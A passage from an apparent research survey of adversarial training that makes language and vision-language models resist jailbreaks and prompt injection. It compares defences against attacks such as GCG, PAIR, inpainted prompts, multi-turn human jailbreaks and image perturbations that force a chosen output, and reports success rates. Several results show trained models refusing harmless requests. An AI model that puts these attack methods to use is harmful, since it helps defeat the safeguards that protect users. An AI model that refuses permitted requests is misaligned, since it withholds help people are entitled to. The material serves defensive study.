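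Longer training suffixes brought no consistent benefit against PAIR. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 53% with 5-token training suffixes, and was 42% with 20 tokens and 55% with 50. The simplified model doesn't include attacks that rewrite the request, as PAIR does, so it can't predict how training on suffixes affects them.

### The same theory applied to embeddings

Fu and Wang added a trainable embedding matrix W to this model. Their bound falls as the training perturbation grows because the weights shrink, as they do with suffixes. The theorem requires embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs. Language models meet this condition if each token counts as its own input dimension. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

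A more serious problem is that training can change W. In the simplified model, doubling W and dividing the attention matrix by four doesn't change any prediction on unperturbed prompts, but halves the effect of a fixed-size embedding perturbation. Training can therefore make the perturbations harmless by enlarging the embeddings. If W's singular values grow in proportion to ε, the bound doesn't fall as ε increases. The argument that larger perturbations bring more robustness holds only if something keeps the embeddings from growing.

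Fu and Wang's penalty on the variance of W's singular values is

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where σ̄ is the mean of the singular values σᵢ. The penalty discourages both very large and very small values, and adds 9% to 36% to the training time.

Its clearest benefit was on Llama 2, where GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, while the win rate fell by less than two points. On Qwen2.5 and Gemma, the success rates of both attacks fell by less than four points. Fu and Wang then varied β from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and found no consistent effect. They suspect that their optimizer, which rescales gradients, canceled out the changes in β. Another explanation is that most of the improvement came from the smaller weight these runs gave the adversarial loss. A run with that weight and β = 0 could test this.

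### Giving hard prompts more weight

WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, changes only how training combines the losses of different prompts. CAT and MixAT average them, so a few prompts on which the model fails badly may have little influence. WARDEN instead minimizes the worst average loss over all reweightings of the prompts that stay within a distance ρ of equal weights. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. With L₁ to L_B for the adversarial losses in a minibatch, the problem reduces to minimizing

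$$\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)$$

where κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The gradient of this expression weights each prompt in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/(λ+κ)). If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at λ + κ = 1 but only 55% at λ + κ = 10.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how λ is chosen. On Mistral with CAPO, the average rate was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5, worse than the 44.1% of CAPO alone. Learning λ along with the model's weights gave 36.9%, and solving for the best λ at every update gave 20.6%. Finding the best λ takes little time because it is a one-dimensional convex problem.

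WARDEN also improved stronger methods, but by smaller amounts. It lowered the average attack success rate from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT on Mistral, and from 3.1% to 1.3% for MixAT on Llama 3. For MixAT, only GCG's success rate changed, falling from 12.5% (five of 40 requests) to 5% (two of 40).

Zhang and colleagues didn't test PAIR or PAP, so CAT's average of 10% on Mistral leaves out the kind of attack CAT is most vulnerable to. It's unclear whether reweighting helps against such attacks, since it can only emphasize prompts and perturbations already in the training data.

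### Costs and weaknesses

The table gives training compute relative to CAT, mostly based on the Zephyr timings in *MixAT*. These figures are rough because the methods make different numbers of updates and some runs used different GPUs. "Largest model" includes tests by other researchers.

| Method | What the attacker changes | Cost (CAT = 1) | Largest model | Measured weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
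| R2D2 | Suffix tokens | About 10 | 7B | PAP succeeds on 65% of requests to Zephyr |
| CAT | Embeddings | 1 | 32B | PAIR succeeds on 65% of requests to Qwen2.5 32B |
| Untargeted latent training | Activations in one layer | No comparable figure | 7B | Some runs strengthen backdoors |
| Targeted latent training | Activations in several layers | About 0.5 | 14B | PAIR succeeds on 42.5% of requests to Qwen2.5 14B |
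| MixAT | Paraphrase, then embeddings | About 0.6 | 32B | Refuses 53% of XSTest requests on Qwen2.5 32B |
| MixAT with GCG | Paraphrase or suffix, then embeddings | About 5 | 14B | Refuses 53% of XSTest requests on Qwen2.5 14B |
| GCG training with short suffixes | Up to 20 suffix tokens | No comparable figure (12 to 14 hours) | 8B | PAIR succeeds on 42% of requests to Vicuna |
| CAT with the singular-value penalty | Embeddings | 1.1 to 1.4 | 8B | Win rate on Llama 3.1 falls from 86% to 30% |
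| WARDEN | Same as the method it modifies | About the same as that method | 8B | With CAPO, Zephyr refuses about half of harmless requests |

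## Multimodal models: making the image encoder robust

An attacker can run PGD on the pixels of an image given to a multimodal model, as with a classifier, and skip the slow search for tokens. The attacker can also gain more than the wrong label a classifier would give, because an altered image can make a multimodal model write a whole sentence of the attacker's choice.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, showed this on LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model with about 7 billion weights. They picked six target texts, including a false warning that financial markets were crashing, and attacked 25 images for each text with 10,000 gradient steps. At ε = 2/255, a change that people can't see, LLaVA produced the exact target text in all 150 cases. An attacker could post such images online, and anyone who asked LLaVA about one would get the target text.

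### Why researchers usually train only the encoder

LLaVA has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, one per patch. A small network called the connector converts these into vectors that the language model can process like token embeddings. The language model then generates an answer from these vectors and the user's text.

The encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP can also classify images into categories it was never trained to label, which is called zero-shot classification. If φ(x) is the vector of image x and ψ(t_k) is the vector of a text such as "A photo of a dog", the score of class k is

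$$f_k(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_k)\big)$$

and the class with the highest score wins.

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have different language models and connectors, but the developers of both kept CLIP's weights fixed during training. The two models therefore share a weakness. When Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA, LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Replacing CLIP with a robust encoder could protect both models.

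Training the encoder alone also takes much less computation. The encoder has 304 million weights, about 4% of LLaVA's total, and attacking it doesn't require running the language model. Attackers can save computation the same way. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients only through the encoder, which takes less memory and time but still works on several models.

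### TeCoA: adversarial images with text labels

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on labeled images. It applies the usual cross-entropy loss to CLIP's zero-shot scores:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}$$

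The attack moves the image's vector away from the vector of the text for its correct class, and training moves it back while keeping the text encoder fixed. Robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

The original version took two PGD steps at ε = 1/255 and trained for ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues switched to ten steps and two epochs. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the same settings because they give better results. The stronger attack doesn't make training longer, since each image goes through 22 passes in total instead of 30.

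Schlarmann and colleagues point out two flaws in the TeCoA loss. It uses only the names of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the vectors of other things. It also ignores the length of a vector, because the cosine depends only on direction. CLIP gives the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) the same scores, but if training changed the first into the second, LLaVA's connector would receive numbers ten times as large as those it was trained on.

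### FARE: keeping the original features

FARE, the method Schlarmann and colleagues propose instead, needs neither labels nor text. With φ₀ for the original encoder, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack looks for the perturbation that moves the image's vector furthest from the one the original encoder gives the clean image. Training then pulls the perturbed image's vector back to that original vector. Since δ = 0 is also allowed, a low loss means that clean images keep nearly the same vectors, so the connector and the language model can stay unchanged.

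Keeping the vectors close to their original positions also preserves zero-shot classification. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if fine-tuning moves an image's vector by a distance D, its cosine similarity with any text's vector changes by at most 2D/‖φ₀(x)‖₂. For a vector of length 10 that moves by 1, the change is at most 0.2.

Measured by the number of passes over images, fine-tuning on ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Fine-tuning ran for two epochs on 1.28 million images, with 11 passes per image in each epoch, for a total of about 28 million passes. CLIP's training made 32 passes over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion.

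The table shows LLaVA's results with each encoder, without an attack and under attack at ε = 4/255. Both robust encoders were trained at the same budget. COCO is a captioning test scored by CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about the writing in photographs.

| Encoder | COCO clean | COCO attacked | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 attacked | TextVQA clean | TextVQA attacked |
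|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

FARE does less damage than TeCoA and is about as robust. With either encoder, none of the 150 attacks at this budget produced any of the six target texts. But an attacker who only wants to make the answer worse often still succeeds, since FARE's captioning score drops by 60% under attack. Both encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture.

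TeCoA, which trains with ImageNet labels, had 44.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 33.3% for FARE. On 13 other datasets, robust accuracy was almost equal, at 31.9% for TeCoA and 32.4% for FARE, and FARE's clean accuracy was seven points higher.

Researchers have continued to improve this kind of fine-tuning. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also replaces LLaVA's encoder with a fine-tuned one. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) proposes fine-tuning CLIP in a way that is closer to its original training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods on CoCa, another image–text model. Its own method had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on all eleven reported measures and than FARE on ten.

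### Training the encoder robustly from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, argue that brief fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet. They trained an encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on DataComp-1B, with a fixed text encoder and the kind of image–caption loss used in AdvXL. They also added a loss for writing captions. As in AdvXL, most of the training used small images and weak attacks:

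| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | ε | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

This training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Based on a rough count of patches, passes and weights, it used about 500 times as much computation as FARE's fine-tuning. That is close to what the original CLIP encoder's training used, because the small images offset most of the computation added by the attacks. The same three stages without attacks would need less than a third as much. FARE therefore requires far less computation for someone who already has CLIP, but the gap narrows for someone who has to train a new encoder anyway.

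Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP. In a second version, they also attacked the images while teaching LLaVA to follow instructions, a stage called instruction tuning. The objective is the usual min–max one, applied to the tokens of the correct answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\sum_t\log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid x+\delta,\;q,\;y_{<t}\big)$$

Here q is the instruction and y_t is the t-th token of the answer. The version in the table used five PGD steps at 8/255 and took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs.

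| LLaVA with | COCO clean | COCO at 4/255 | COCO at 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 | VQAv2 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, attacked tuning | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

ΔCLIP was roughly twice as robust as FARE and lost almost nothing on clean images. The second layer of defense helped mainly at the larger budget, and it lowered clean scores.

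Part of ΔCLIP's lead may come from its size, since it has about twice as many weights as the FARE encoder and takes larger images. Its robustness also varied with the type of image. On photographs of cars, its zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE, but on satellite images it was only 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for FARE.

### Reusing a robust classifier

Reusing a robust encoder that someone else has trained takes less compute. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used the two largest AdvXL classifiers as image encoders and trained LLaVA's connector and language model with them, without attacks. With the larger classifier, the COCO score at 4/255 was 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE.

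The robust encoder made LLaVA worse at reading text in images. Its clean accuracy on TextVQA was 24.3%, compared with 44.1% for CLIP and 33.4% for FARE. Malik and colleagues tried giving LLaVA both the robust encoder and CLIP. Clean performance recovered completely, but an attacker then only had to fool the less robust one. Under a weaker attack at 4/255, the COCO score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone.

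Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a better solution, which was to use AdvXL encoders saved before the final fine-tuning on ImageNet's class labels. For the ViT-H encoder, clean TextVQA accuracy was 42.3% without the ImageNet fine-tuning and 21.0% with it. Fine-tuning the encoder to classify 1,000 kinds of object had apparently removed much of its ability to represent written text.

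They also compared encoders of the same size as CLIP's. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with a strong attack at 8/255:

| Encoder | Captions clean | Captions attacked | Questions clean | Questions attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL before ImageNet | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
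| The same, attacked tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

This is better evidence for large-scale robust training than the ΔCLIP comparison because the gain can't come from a larger model, though the amount and kind of data still differ. A smaller transformer trained robustly on ImageNet alone did worse than FARE, at 7.3 and 10.1% under attack, so robust training from scratch isn't enough by itself.

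Both groups found that training on attacked images during instruction tuning fails if the encoder is the original CLIP. In the 2026 tests, the captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores on attacked images were zero. The attacker can probably move a fragile encoder's vectors so far that the image no longer helps predict the answer, so the language model learns to rely on the image less.

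Wang and colleagues kept training their robust encoder during this stage, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. Malik and colleagues kept theirs fixed because they found that training it lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, uses an image encoder with a different design from CLIP's. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that attacks cut the model's accuracy to 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering. A method that needs only 2,000 adversarial examples raised these figures to 76.7% and 73.8% with no loss on clean images. The figures appear to be relative to clean performance, so they aren't comparable with the LLaVA scores above.

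### One-step training

TeCoA and the first stage of ΔCLIP used two attack steps, and FARE used ten. Schlarmann and colleagues reasoned that short fine-tuning might need stronger attacks to make up for having few epochs. Cutting FARE to one step would reduce its passes from 22 to four per image, but the whole run already takes little compute. For ΔCLIP, using one step in all three stages would save about 40% of a very large computation.

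The closest test of one-step training is in 2026 experiments by Malik and colleagues, who varied the number of attack steps during instruction tuning. Under attack, the captioning score was 42.1 with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five, and the question-answering score was 27.3%, 30.2% and 29.8%. Catastrophic overfitting would have pushed the one-step scores close to zero. But the encoder was already robust and stayed fixed, so training couldn't make the part of the model closest to the pixels more curved.

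Experiments on classifiers suggest that one-step fine-tuning of an encoder could work. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM is much less likely to collapse when fine-tuning a pretrained model than when training from scratch. When only a final linear layer was trainable, FGSM did not collapse even at ε = 32/255. *SORA* also found that small vision transformers stayed nearly linear along the attack direction during one-step training. However, some of Wu and colleagues' transformers lost all robustness when trained on ImageNet with FGSM-RS, so one-step training would be riskier for ΔCLIP's long training from scratch than for fine-tuning.

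A one-step version of FARE would need a random start from the first update. When fine-tuning begins, φ and φ₀ are the same network, so the loss at an unperturbed image is zero, its minimum. The gradient there is also zero, so FGSM starting from zero perturbation would not change the image.

### What a robust encoder leaves open

A robust encoder does not protect against harmful requests made in plain text. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 such requests along with an image. When the image was unaltered, LLaVA complied with 12 requests using CLIP and 13 using FARE. FARE helped only when the image was perturbed. At ε = 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 requests using CLIP and 23 using FARE. Suffix attacks and rewritten requests reach the language model without passing through the encoder, so defending against them takes separate training, such as the embedding methods for language models.

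Instructions written legibly in an image are harder to classify as an attack, because an encoder is supposed to represent text faithfully and a pixel budget doesn't apply to text that anyone can see. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested an attack called HADES, which puts the harmful part of a request into the image as text and adds a harmful picture. It succeeded 62.4% of the time with CLIP, 55.9% with FARE, and 48.1% and 45.4% with the two AdvXL encoders. Some of that improvement may only reflect being worse at reading text, since the AdvXL encoders also did worst on TextVQA. Repeating the test with the versions saved before ImageNet fine-tuning, which read much better, would help show whether it does.

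Robust training may even push attackers toward putting readable text in images. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust models at ε = 16/255, parts of the target text appeared in the perturbed images, although the attack used ordinary gradient search. They suggest adding images with misleading text to the training data.

Larger perturbations can also make the exact-text attacks work again. At 16/255, LLaVA produced the attacker's target text in 39 of 60 attacks (65%) with FARE, and in 2 of 60 (3.3%) with ΔCLIP plus attacked tuning.

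Adversarially trained encoders can be less robust than CLIP to everyday image damage. Malik and colleagues measured how far captioning scores fell between the mildest and most severe versions of each kind of damage. For fog, scores fell 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 57% with the largest AdvXL encoder. For reduced contrast, they fell 31%, 94% and 96%. The AdvXL encoder did better than CLIP on random noise, which resembles the perturbations it trained on. Training directly on damaged images may not solve the problem. Gao, Agarwal and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* that the benefit didn't extend to kinds of damage missing from the training data.

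A patch attack changes a small area of an image by any amount, as a sticker would. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) fine-tunes the encoder against such patches in models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. Training uses every intermediate patch the attack produces, not just the final one, and restarts the patch at regular intervals so that the encoder doesn't adapt to a single pattern. As with FARE, the rest of the model needs no retraining.

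## Whether the robustness survives stronger attacks and larger scale

Embedding attacks greatly reduced the computation needed to train robust language models, but testing those models still takes a lot. Xhonneux and colleagues tested on only 40 harmful requests because running attacks like GCG on more would have taken too much computation. Other researchers have since attacked models of this kind with methods their developers hadn't used, and in most cases where the reported success rate was low, the new attacks succeeded more often.

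### An attack outside the training data

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several training methods against an attack called inpainting. The attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text instead of writing only from left to right. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model fills in prompts that could plausibly have led to it. These prompts aren't tuned to one target model, so they tend to work on many.

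The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B. The last column uses the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
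| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The GCG and PAIR attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time against models trained with CAT, latent training or MixAT, but inpainting succeeded at least 77% of the time against all three. On Qwen2.5 14B, inpainting succeeded 92% of the time against CAT and 75% against MixAT.

Hu and colleagues explain this by two sources of error. First, a weak attack during training underestimates the worst-case loss. Second, training averages this loss over a small set of examples instead of all the prompts and answers that can occur. A better attack reduces the first error but does not help with prompts far from every example in the set.

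Their own method, DAT (distributional adversarial training), addresses this second error. They generated 1,000 inpainted prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors, kept the 16 that worked best, and ran CAT on those. They also proved that if the loss always stays between −M and M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of at most ε, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\epsilon$$

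where R_pop is the average worst-case loss on real prompts and R_diff is the same average on generated ones. Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the bound is trivial, since two numbers between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M. Nobody knows how large ε is for real prompts, so the theorem is a reason to try the method and not a guarantee.

DAT trained on inpainted prompts, although for a different set of requests, so its 32% was not measured on an unfamiliar attack. GCG and PAIR allow a fairer comparison with CAT, since neither DAT nor CAT trained on them. DAT did somewhat better than CAT against PAIR and somewhat worse against GCG. A method usually does best against the attack it trained on. In *MixAT*'s tests, for example, R2D2, which trained on GCG, resisted it better than MixAT did.

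Training still needed the embedding attack even when new prompts were added. When Hu and colleagues trained on inpainted prompts alone, inpainting succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88%. With DAT, the second attack never succeeded.

### Human attackers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test LLM defenses through an ordinary chat window with no limit on the number of turns. Up to three red teamers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, and each had at most 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both confirmed it.

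People succeeded on 75.4% of the requests against a Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 10.0%. The gap was similar for circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to divert its internal activations when it starts to produce something harmful: people succeeded on 51.7% of the requests and the automated attacks on 8.3%.

Successful attacks on the latent-trained model took 17 minutes on average. Across all the defenses in the study, more than 90% of successful attacks needed more than one turn. CAT, latent training and MixAT train mostly on single harmful requests, so their training data includes few, if any, conversations that build gradually toward a harmful request.

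Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures too closely. The human attackers had several turns and the automated attacks only one, so the study can't separate human ingenuity from the effect of longer conversations. It also has no results for an ordinary Llama 3, so it is hard to tell how much latent training slowed the attackers down. One red teamer thought the model was only marginally harder to break than normal Llama 3, while others found it stronger than most models they had attacked. Some also complained that it refused harmless questions, especially after it had already refused a harmful one.

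### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Image researchers came to distrust defenses that had been tested only against weak or fixed attacks, and built AutoAttack partly for that reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. They used gradient-based attacks, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and a search that evolved prompts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

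The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the papers that introduced the defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page.

Three of the 12 defenses train the model on attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a prompt-injection defense, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time under an adaptive search. Circuit breakers failed on every request, and StruQ, another prompt-injection defense, failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results to those of image networks trained on weak or precomputed perturbations. In their view, only training that optimizes the attack inside the training loop has produced real robustness,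 and only "for the space of attacks used during optimization".

That qualification matters more for text than for images, because a small ball around a prompt's embeddings contains almost none of the other prompts an attacker might type. Recomputing the attack at every update can make a model robust to perturbations inside the ball but leave it vulnerable to inpainting attacks or to attacks spread over many turns of conversation.

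One of the 12 defenses, Data Sentinel, is a detector trained with a min–max objective. It also failed, against an attack that redefined the user's task in terms that looked legitimate. None of the 12 was CAT, latent training or MixAT, so the tests by Hu et al. and Li et al. are more direct evidence about those methods.

Language models also lack an automatic test as dependable as PGD. On a selected subset of defenses and scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. Even with a gradient attack, small choices in the setup can make a defense look strong. In the original evaluation of circuit breakers, embedding attacks had success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised both rates to 100% with a few changes to the attack.

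### When both sides spend more

A defender can respond to stronger attacks by training longer or using a larger model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most tasks were classification tasks, such as recognizing spam, because even the small models can do them and a successful attack is easy to define. The main attack was GCG with a ten-token suffix.

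Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another, despite being more than 50 times as large.

Spending more on the attack helped much more predictably. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

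$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

When ρ is small, the success rate is nearly proportional to κᵃ. If a = 0.5, for example, an attacker who quadruples κ doubles the success rate from 1% to 2%.

Howe and colleagues trained models adversarially using a pool of attacked examples, as R2D2 does. In each round, they attacked 200 examples using the current model, added them to the pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 over the run because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness but more compute, because each pass through a larger model takes more compute.

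To compare the two sides, they asked how much compute A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On the spam task, the relationship is roughly

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

for every model size they tested. Suppose that s = 0.5. Doubling the training compute then makes the attack only 1.4 times as expensive, so an attacker who also doubles spending comes out ahead.

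For the same training compute, larger models took more compute to attack than smaller ones. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than training it to resist. But the trend comes from spam filters with at most 12 billion weights, and chat models may behave differently.

Training methods that need less compute would also help the defender, but perhaps only as a one-time gain. Howe and colleagues used GCG in training and suggest that embedding or latent attacks might improve the slope. If such attacks only reduce the compute needed for each training example, the slope stays the same. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that an embedding attack takes 128.5 times less compute than R2D2's search. With s = 0.5, the attacker would need about 11 times as much compute (√128.5) to keep up, and after that further doublings of compute would again favor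 the attacker. This estimate assumes that training on an embedding attack improves robustness as much as training on a GCG suffix.

The compute used for defense and for attack also isn't directly comparable. A defender trains once and protects every user of the model, whereas Howe and colleagues count attack compute per example. But an attacker who finds a prompt that works in many situations can also spread the compute used to find it over many attacks.

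Robustness to GCG carried over well to BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. When the researchers moved the GCG string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably withstood it. The algorithm was the same in each case, so the robustness gained in training depended on the string's position.

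### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a lot of compute, and don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that real attackers have budgets, so making attacks expensive could be as useful as making them fail. The disagreement is partly about who the attacker is. The cost of a day on a GPU cluster would deter someone looking for one harmful answer, but not someone who could use the resulting prompt against thousands of people.

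They count an attack's floating-point operations, using the standard estimate of 2NL for a forward pass through a model with N weights on L tokens. One TFLOP is 10¹² operations. Their main measure is the average compute used per request by the time half of the requests have produced a harmful answer. The next table gives this figure for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with the success rate after ten steps. JailBroken is an attack that uses little compute and disguises the request in one of eight preset ways.

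| Model size | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 TFLOPs, 99% | 15.5 TFLOPs, 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs, 99% |
| 3B | 173.7 TFLOPs, 81% | 33.9 TFLOPs, 97% | 13.4 TFLOPs, 98% |
| 7B | 399.7 TFLOPs, 73% | 38.9 TFLOPs, 97% | 22.8 TFLOPs, 94% |

Going from 0.5 to 7 billion weights made GCG 20 times as expensive but JailBroken only 2.8 times. An attacker would simply choose JailBroken.

Much of this contrast comes from the compute each attack step takes, not from better refusals. Each GCG step runs the target model on 128 candidate suffixes, so a step takes almost 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times as large. A JailBroken step needs one answer from the target and a verdict from a separate judge with 8 billion weights, and the judge takes the same compute whatever the target's size. The success rates aren't affected by compute per step, and they also show less benefit against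 the attacks that take little compute. They probably understate GCG's strength, though, because it normally runs for hundreds of steps.

Safety training can also make a model more robust to one attack but less robust to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. PAIR, which writes such prompts, succeeded 98% of the time against the original model and 75% against the SafeRL version, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, which included nothing like GCG's strings of odd tokens. They did not test any model trained with CAT, latent training or MixAT, and none of their attacks adapted to a defense.

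### How Google trained Gemini

Commercial models now read people's email and act on their behalf, which gives developers another reason to worry about prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist it.

The researchers first wrote many realistic conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email. Automated attacks then produced thousands of hidden instructions that made the model leak private data. For each instruction, the researchers generated a response that ignored it and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini on these pairs and also used some reinforcement learning.

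The result depended heavily on the test. On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% for that model to 18% for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
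| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor Critic write fluent text, while Beam Search produces random-looking tokens. As with CAT, training nearly eliminated successful attacks that used random-looking tokens but did much less against fluent ones. Against TAP, it also helped less with the calendar tool, which Shi and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Attack success fell by an average of 47 points over all six comparisons.

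TAP used 2,160 queries in each scenario against Gemini 2.5, fewer than against Gemini 2.0. Attacks on the smaller "Flash" version of Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made fluent attacks harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's.

The training did not noticeably harm Gemini's other abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored on a par with other top models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. Many of the small open models, by contrast, began refusing harmless requests. Prompt injection may be easier to train against without this side effect, because the correct response is to carry on with the user's task instead of refusing it.

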